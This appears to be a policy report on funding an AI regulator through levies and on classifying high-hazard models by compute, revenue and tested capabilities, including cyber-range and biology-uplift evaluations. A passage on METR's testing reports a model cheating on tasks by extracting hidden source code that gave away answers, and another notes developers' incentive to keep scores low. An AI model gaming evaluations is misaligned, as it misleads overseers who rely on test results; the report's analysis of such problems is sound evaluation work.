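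The proposed rate of 0.05% looks high enough. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* gives the four companies' combined plans after their first-quarter results, not audited spending. If all of that spending counted, the charge would raise about $360 million, or an average of about $90 million per company. Some of it would not count, since Amazon's total presumably includes parcel warehouses. The charge would still raise $200 million if at least $400 billion of the spending, or 55%, was for general-purpose AI.

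However, capital spending does not track AI development well. A developer that rents computing power usually records the rent as an operating cost. A charge on capital spending would therefore fall on the company that builds a data centre and take little from a developer that trains its models there. Start-ups would benefit because most rent, but a large developer could avoid the charge by renting too. An open-weight developer with its own data centres would pay even if it gave its models away.

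Capital spending can also fall quickly. If the four companies halved their plans, the fund would raise about $180 million at best, and the existing models would still need testing. If the four spent equal amounts, each would supply a quarter of the money. Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pool their money by agreement, with philanthropic gifts on top. Letting the fund choose the assessors protects each assessor from a single company, but a company that disliked its assessments could still reduce its contribution to the fund.

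### Charging for computing power

If customers spent $500 billion a year on computing in US data centres, a 0.04% levy of the kind Thomas proposes would raise $200 million a year. It would add $400 to a $1 million computing bill, which a start-up would barely notice. The largest users, including the developers that train frontier models, would pay the most.

The charge would cover some companies that other levies miss. A foreign developer would contribute whenever a customer ran its model in an American data centre, and so would a company that ran a free open-weight model there. A person running a model at home would pay nothing, and a developer would pay nothing for training done abroad. A hospital that rents servers for patient records would pay unless the statute limited the charge to AI computing. Charging the hospital would conflict with the principle that those who create a risk should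 pay for its regulation, although the amounts are small.

The charge is hardest to define for a company that supplies its own computing power. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, there is no customer's bill to take a percentage of. The statute would have to put a price on this internal use, or Google would have an advantage over rivals that rent.

The levy would give each developer less influence over the regulator's budget, as Thomas intends, because a developer that postpones a release still uses computing power and many other customers also pay. But only a few companies would hand over most of the money, and some of them, including Google, also develop frontier models. The law could treat the charge like a sales tax, which a shop collects from customers but may not keep.

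A combination of hourly fees and a levy on computing power would probably work better than any single basis. Hourly fees could raise the $50 million spent on reviews, and a 0.03% levy on computing power could raise the other $150 million. Each developer would then pay for the review of its own model, but most of the regulator's income would not depend on when companies released models.

### The EU's fee for very large platforms

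The European Union already charges large digital companies for their own supervision. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users a month in the EU, and the European Commission supervises them for an annual fee. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026. The fee therefore now covers an AI product, which qualified by its number of users rather than by a test of the model's capabilities.

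The European Commission sets the fee by dividing its estimated costs for the coming year by the number of services on the list, then adjusting each service's amount according to its number of users. No provider can owe more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year (European Commission, 2023). A provider with a net income of €10 billion therefore owes at most €5 million, and one that made a loss owes nothing. The same cap would leave a serious gap in an AI levy, because a developer can lose money for years while training some of the most capable models.

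The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its work in 2025, Euronews (2025) reported. It spent only €42.6 million, partly because new staff arrived later than planned. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says the Commission will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. It charged €54.8 million in 2025 for its work in 2026.

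These accounts also provide a check on the $200 million example. The Commission's 138 full-time-equivalent staff cost an average of about €153,000 each, so 200 would cost about €31 million. Most of the example budget therefore comes from Thomas's assumption about pay. But the Commission spent slightly more on computer systems, outside experts and other support than on staff. If an AI regulator paid 200 specialists $1 million each and divided its spending the same way, it would cost about $400 million, and every charge in the table would double.

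### The court cases over the EU fee

Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had estimated the number of users with data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb (General Court of the European Union, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). It had attached its method to each company's decision.

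The court objected that the Commission had not put its method for counting users in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the judgments, a delegated act was required because counting users is an essential part of setting the fee. The court found no error in the companies' duty to pay. It kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt the method correctly and issue new bills.

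At the end of March 2026 both judgments were under appeal, so the 12 months had not begun. Eleven cases over the fees were in progress, including the two appeals. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat had filed new cases objecting to the use of profits from the whole corporate group and to the way the Commission counts users, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The fees are small for companies of this size. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That would be about a fifth of the total fees for that year.

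However, every provider paid its 2025 fee by the 31 December deadline, including those that were suing.

### Ofcom's fees in Britain

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, charges by revenue. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires it to recover the cost of regulating online services from the companies that provide them. According to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), it divides its costs by the combined qualifying revenue of all the companies that have to pay, then charges each company that percentage of its own qualifying revenue. Qualifying revenue includes worldwide revenue from the parts of a service where people may encounter search results, pornography or other users' posts.

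A company owes no fee under the Online Safety Act if its qualifying revenue is below £250 million, or if it earns less than £10 million from British users. Small services still have safety duties under the Act, so Ofcom can regulate a company without charging it. An AI law could likewise impose safety duties but no fee on a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers.

The threshold gives companies little incentive to stay small. Before setting the final rate, Ofcom indicated it would be between 0.02% and 0.03%, according to Biometric Update's *Meta challenges UK Online Safety Act fines tied to global revenue*. At 0.03%, a company that reached £250 million in revenue would owe £75,000.

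Ofcom's rules also cover companies that sell several products together. When some of a company's revenue depends on the regulated part of its service, the company should count a "just and reasonable" share of that revenue. It has to explain its method, and a senior manager has to confirm that the evidence is accurate and complete. These rules would help determine how much revenue to count for an AI assistant inside an office suite, though the company would still make the first estimate. More than 40 companies submitted details for the first year, and Ofcom had to ask some of them for more information before it could send invoices in October 2026.

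Ofcom bases the first year's fees on revenue from 2024. Using an earlier year gives it time to check the figures, but an AI levy with the same delay would undercharge a developer whose sales were doubling every year.

Meta has challenged the use of worldwide revenue. It argues that Ofcom defined qualifying revenue too broadly and that fees and fines should depend on the services regulated in each country, according to UA.News' *Meta challenges Ofcom’s UK fees and fines methodology*. Ofcom replies that worldwide revenue sets only the maximum fine, and that any fine must be proportionate. The High Court heard the case in October 2026 and had not ruled by around the end of that month, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*.

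Meta's fee is probably not the main issue. Biometric Update cites an estimate of a few tens of millions of pounds a year, compared with a maximum fine of around $16 billion. Ofcom recovers the same total whichever revenue it counts, so a win for Meta would mostly change how companies split the cost. It could still cause trouble in the short term because Ofcom might have to refund money it had already collected, according to The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*.

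### How to make a levy secure

The European judgments are a good reason to put the whole formula into law, including how to measure whatever is being charged for, before the regulator sends its first invoice. For a levy on computing power, the law should define a provider, set a price for a company's internal use and specify whether ordinary cloud storage counts. Companies could still sue, but they would be less likely to win on the ground that a definition was in the wrong document.

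The formula should derive the rate from an approved budget, as Ofcom's does. A fixed 0.05% of capital spending could give a $200 million regulator $160 million more than it needed. Capping each company's share would reduce the regulator's dependence on the largest payer. In the revenue example, a 25% cap would cut the largest bill from $80 million to $50 million but raise the other developers' rate from 0.2% to 0.25%. This is a subsidy to the biggest company, though it may be worth accepting for the sake of independence.

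The regulator also needs a reserve. With a 25% cap, $50 million would cover a year in which the largest company refused to pay or won a refund. A reserve would also help in a downturn. If Thomas's proposed upper limit on the computing levy were 0.06% and spending fell from $500 billion to $250 billion, the levy could raise no more than $150 million, and the reserve would cover the gap for one year. The law would have to allow a reserve explicitly, because both the EU and Ofcom carry a surplus forward into the calculation of later fees.

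Finally, a company should have to pay the charge on a fixed date, whatever the regulator has found, and keep paying while it appeals. It could recover any overcharge if it won, but could not withhold payment to bargain over a test result.

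## Which rules decide today whether an AI model counts as high hazard?

A regulator cannot bill or inspect developers until it knows which models its rules cover. AI has no equivalent of the COMAH list, which names substances and gives a quantity for each. Legislators in Europe and three American states rely mostly on how much computation was used to train a model. The US government uses a secret test of hacking ability, and the largest developers apply their own capability thresholds.

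### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act calls AI systems "high-risk" when they have sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, even if the underlying model is simple. The closest thing in EU law to a high-hazard classification is the Act's class for the most powerful models, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high-impact capabilities", assessed with benchmarks or other suitable technical tools. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The second is that the European Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent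 impact.

In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute. Under the same article, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, about 4,000 such chips would take 13 weeks to reach 10²⁵.

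A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

When the Commission designates a model itself, it considers the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

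- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
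- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria measure how many people a failure could affect and have little to do with what the model can do. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that proposes making the number of users a key indicator. This indicator would cover a popular chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it would miss a powerful model that a developer uses only internally.

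The definition did not change in 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the year's main revision of the Act, amended Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by April the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. The threshold has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

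The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from a company that breaks the rules with certain AI systems, including many that the company builds on its own general-purpose model. Like HSE's Fee for Intervention, this raises no money from companies that comply.

### Compute and revenue in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has one test for the model and another for the company. A general-purpose model is a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. The developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also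 publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A start-up with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore have to report incidents but would not need a framework. A company with $100 billion in revenue whose largest model was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have neither duty. California's revenue threshold exempts small companies from part of the safety law, even if their model is as dangerous as a large company's, whereas Ofcom's exempts them only from paying a fee.

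New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now uses the same two figures. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test, and it adds a requirement for annual independent audits. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

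### The federal government's secret threshold

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order contains no compute figure.

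The order gives "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials. Read literally, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. The law firm commentary *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (Cooley, 2026) takes it to mean that the director also designates individual models. Under either reading, an intelligence agency makes the decision, and the order gives developers no procedure for contesting it.

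Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order places this access before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) places it later, describing it as a review before public release. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. However, the government had other means of pressure, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

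The White House said it finished the framework by its August deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to The Next Web. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. The questions in a hacking test should be secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the threshold. An examination board can publish the syllabus and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. A secret threshold would also be a poor basis for a levy, because developers could not check whether they owed anything.

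| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who sets the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | None | EU legislators, though the Commission can change the number |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Training compute (10²⁶ operations in California and New York) | Revenue (above $500 million in California and New York) | State legislatures |
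| US executive order | Hacking ability on a classified benchmark | None | The director of the NSA |

### The developers' own levels

The largest developers classify their models by capability, under policies they write and apply themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The framework measures that assistance against the tools available in 2021, so a model's rating does not fall because rival models offer the same help.

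A model rated High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI can release it. A model rated Critical needs them during development as well, because a thief or a careless employee could cause a disaster with it before its release. In cybersecurity, a model would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

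Anthropic divides chemical and biological dangers by the kind of weapon. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help with novel weapons that could do far more damage, and calls for stronger protection. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It tests models for early signs that they are approaching a level, then reviews whether its security and controls on use are good enough.

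All three companies classify by hazard first and consider safeguards afterwards, as COMAH does. But their levels don't correspond. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar for biology, while the upper levels, OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2, are defined in different terms. Two companies could therefore classify equally dangerous models differently, even if both tested them accurately.

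California's law gives these private levels some legal weight. Large developers must publish a framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise a company that doesn't follow its own framework. The law uses compute and revenue to determine which companies it covers, but each company still decides which capabilities count as dangerous.

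### Why legislators chose compute

Compute is attractive mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. By the time anyone can evaluate the model's capabilities, the developer has already paid for training and may be using the model internally. Heim and Koessler add that the company renting out the chips can verify the figure without learning how the model works.

A compute threshold is also fairly hard to evade. A developer can stay below it by training with less compute, but with a given method that usually produces a weaker, less concerning model. Because compute is expensive, the threshold exempts most small firms without a revenue test.

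Rules can set different compute thresholds for different dangers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required reports on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³, a thousandth of that. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how to draft these definitions, notes that the order also had a broader definition based on dangerous capabilities. A model met that definition even if its developer had added safeguards against the use of those capabilities.

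Even a well-chosen compute threshold soon becomes outdated. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it rises from the EU's threshold to California's in about 20 months.

### What weakens a compute threshold

Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched with 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029. The 2029 model would be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

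A model's ability also depends increasingly on how much computation it uses when it runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Two customers can get very different results from the same model because one pays for ten seconds of work and the other for ten hours. A threshold on training compute cannot distinguish between these uses, since the training compute is the same in both.

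Another problem is distillation, in which a developer uses the outputs of a large model to train a smaller one. The smaller model can acquire much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. A rule like this works only if the regulator can tell where the training data came from, which is difficult when the two developers have no relationship.

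Experts have also changed their minds about which computation to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. But they cited estimates that such later improvements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A year later Heim and other experts worked with Erben on the European study, which recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters. The study says its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

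Counting more of the computation makes the total more accurate. But if 1% more computation can make a model as capable as one with several times the training, then of two models with nearly the same total, one can still be much more dangerous than the other.

### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these criticisms. They conclude that regulators should use compute to select models for closer examination, but generally not to determine their safeguards. Under their approach, a developer that plans a large training run notifies the regulator, and then has to test the model and assess its risks. The results determine what safeguards the model needs. A regulator could impose precautions based on compute alone while it waits for the results, but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

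This is a strong argument against treating 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as a measure of danger. It is less reassuring about dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be evaluated. That is a worse error than making a developer evaluate a harmless model above it. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to cover some of the missed models, particularly narrow scientific ones, but that seems less likely for a general-purpose model that a small team has made by distillation.

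The threshold could reasonably move up or down over time. Better algorithms make smaller models more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But a lower threshold would cover more small firms and give the regulator more to inspect. If tests show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, there is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that which way to move it also depends on how well society can withstand attacks and failures.

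Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of trying to tie it to a particular ability. Tens of models cross the EU's threshold, so this would mean raising it. Under an industry-funded regulator, reviewing 15 models at $2.5 million each, as in the earlier hourly-fee example, would cost developers $37.5 million, while reviewing 50 would cost them $125 million. Some of those bills would go to developers of harmless models.

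### Thresholds on the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company that develops frontier models instead of the individual model. They would identify such companies by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act similarly reserves licensed verifiers for companies with very high revenue and AI spending.

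Covering companies according to how much they spend on AI avoids several of the problems with using compute. A company that spends billions of dollars is covered whether the money goes into training, running models for longer or better algorithms. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether an update is a new model. It can also examine company-wide matters, such as server security, how staff report concerns, and what the company does with models it never releases. Billing is easier too, because companies already keep accounts of their spending.

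A spending threshold aimed at the largest developers would miss a small company with a dangerous model. A team that spends $20 million distilling a frontier model, or removing the safeguards from an open one, would be far below the threshold. A large company might also split its research among affiliates to stay below it, which is why California adds affiliates' revenue together. And a spending threshold doesn't identify which of a company's models need strict safeguards, so the regulator would still have to test them.

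Company thresholds therefore suit duties that apply to a whole organisation, such as audits and security. Adding a lower compute threshold could cover some smaller developers. Neither threshold will reliably identify a cheap but dangerous model, so a regulator also needs the power to designate a model because of what it can do.

### The best models now, or any model that can do X

Definitions based on capability can be relative, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which covers the best models at a given time. They can also be absolute, like OpenAI's High level for biology, which covers any model that can do a particular thing. The two kinds of definition can cover the same models at first and different ones later.

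Suppose that in 2026 only the world's most capable model can break into a typical company's network unaided. One regulator draws a relative line and covers the 15 most capable models. Another draws an absolute line and covers every model that can break into such a network. Both cover the 2026 model. By 2029 developers have released 60 more models that can do it, and 40 of them are more capable than the 2026 model, which now ranks 41st. The relative line no longer covers it, although anyone who has the weights can still use it to attack a network. The absolute line covers all 61 models, including some from small firms that could not have trained anything comparable in 2026.

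Reviewing all 61 at $2.5 million each would cost about $153 million. A regulator with a relative line has a more predictable workload, but it would examine 15 models even in a year when none of them was dangerous. It might, however, find a danger that nobody had thought to list, which an absolute line would not cover.

In May 2024, the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, that covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained in 2024 with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because that standard of performance was fixed, the bill would have covered more developers as algorithms improved. After objections that it would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. As computation got cheaper, the new test would have excluded some models that the compute threshold alone would have covered. The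 governor vetoed the bill.

The EU's rule combines a relative test, high-impact capabilities, with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An old model can therefore still be presumed to belong in the class long after better ones have overtaken it, and its developer could reasonably argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models. If the Commission accepted that argument, it would remove a model whose hazard had not changed, whereas under COMAH a tank with 25 t of chlorine stays in the upper tier even if somebody else builds a larger one.

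An old ability can become less dangerous, though, if defences improve. Companies may use newer models to find and repair the flaws that the 2026 model exploited, and its attacks may then fail against most networks. A regulator could use a relative line to decide which new models to examine first and an absolute line to decide which safeguards a model must keep. It would relax those safeguards only when tests showed that the old attacks no longer worked, however many better models had appeared.

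## Can dangerous capability be measured well enough to classify a model?

To apply a capability threshold, a regulator has to turn a general worry, such as criminals using AI to break into companies, into a test with a pass mark. This takes six steps, illustrated here with a network attack:

1. Describe a route to harm. A criminal who has got into one computer at a company uses a model to take over the rest of the network.
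2. Name the ability the route depends on. The model has to plan and carry out a long attack without an expert's help.
3. Build tasks that stand for that ability, such as a simulated company network with realistic weaknesses.
4. Elicit the model's best performance with good tools, clear instructions and enough time.
5. Choose a pass mark, with a safety margin for errors in the test.
6. Decide whether the model belongs in the high-hazard class.

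An error in an early step affects everything after it. If the testers assume that criminals want a model to work alone, they will miss a model that is dangerous only when a person corrects it every hour.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a version of this method that starts with a list of intolerable outcomes and scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them. Developers then test whether their model could "uniquely" enable one of those scenarios. A model that only repeats textbook information would not count, because an attacker could get the same information from the textbook.

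### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test models on a 32-step attack that runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. An early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The step count is useful because it distinguishes between models that rarely or never finish, and because an attacker who stops at step 22 may already have reached something valuable.

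AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator that tested only the early version would have had an out-of-date result for a model with the same name.

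The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because it has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a regulator puts a model in the high-hazard class if it completes the attack at least half the time. The early version's 30% success rate is below this threshold and the later version's 60% is above it, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure of either classification. The exact 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 7% to 65% for the early version and 26% to 88% for the later one, so both ranges include 50%. Even the improvement is uncertain,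 since two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

More attempts would narrow the intervals. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt but did not report a price. The last column below assumes that every attempt uses all 100 million, at an average of $5 per million.

| Attempts | Interval if 30% succeed | Interval if 60% succeed | Assumed cost |
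|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–65% | 26–88% | $5,000 |
| 40 | 17–47% | 43–75% | $20,000 |
| 100 | 21–40% | 49.7–70% | $50,000 |
| 200 | 24–37% | 53–67% | $100,000 |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many attempts. Forty attempts would be enough to show that a model with a 30% success rate is below the pass mark, but a model at 60% would need more than 100 because it is closer to the mark. A model that succeeded in all ten attempts would have an interval of 69% to 100%, so the regulator could stop after those ten. Even 200 attempts would cost 4% of the $2.5 million review in the earlier hourly-fee example, so wide intervals are one of the cheaper problems to fix.

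It is harder to know whether the result applies to other networks. The interval covers only the chance variation between repeated attacks on The Last Ones. Another company's network might have weaknesses that the model always finds or always misses, and AISI had only two simulated networks. A regulator would learn more from ten attempts on each of 20 networks than from 200 attempts on one, but skilled staff would have to build the networks and keep them secret from developers.

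The 50% pass mark is also questionable, because a criminal can try more than once. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. A regulator might therefore prefer a pass mark of 10%. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 10%, the regulator would need to see 29 failures in a row.

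### The same model with different scores

A test result is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may find a better way to use the model. Mythos Preview was still improving at The Last Ones when it reached the 100-million-token limit. AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, and it limits each to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

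The software around a model can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups for testing the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. The benchmark does not measure danger, but the comparison shows how much the set-up can affect a score. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for it. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the other. The higher score was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a large testing budget does not make up for not knowing how to run the model. OpenAI reports that the same two features raised the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to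 38.3% on the benchmark's public games.

ARC Prize now reports both set-ups because the standard one compares models on equal terms, while the other measures what a model can do with its developer's best tools. A regulator classifying dangerous models should use whichever gives the higher score, since a criminal has no reason to choose a weaker set-up. The regulator will often need the developer's help to find that set-up. OpenAI had good reason to look for settings that improved its score on a prestigious benchmark, but a developer has much less reason to look for them when a high score brings stricter duties. A law could require developers to hand over the best set-up they use.

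Scoring rules can change a result just as much. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

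| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself.

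Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a test of honest software engineering. In a hacking test, though, breaking into the system that holds the answers may be the dangerous ability the regulator is looking for. A regulator should decide how to score cheating for each danger separately, before it sees the results. Otherwise it could change a model's classification by choosing a scoring rule afterwards.

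### A trial in a biology laboratory

A model can also do well on a test without giving anyone much practical help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

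The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to usually detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

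Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A combined analysis estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

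The effect looks larger for tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which may be easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

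But manual skill is only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so repeating the trial now might show a larger effect.

The trial's conditions also differed from those of a real attack. The organisers supplied a laboratory and all the materials, which a criminal would have to obtain. On the other hand, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and a determined criminal might learn to use the models better. The trial did not test whether AI helps experts.

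Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but this is too firm because the sample was small and had a significant outlier. The trial also compared the two models with each other, so it is weak evidence of how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

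Trials like these are slow compared with AI development. One of the laboratory trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict practical help. Two trials at that price would use about 2% of the $200 million budget in the earlier example. METR also suggests that AI companies could pool money for the trials. A levy would be a simple way to collect it.

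### False alarms and misses

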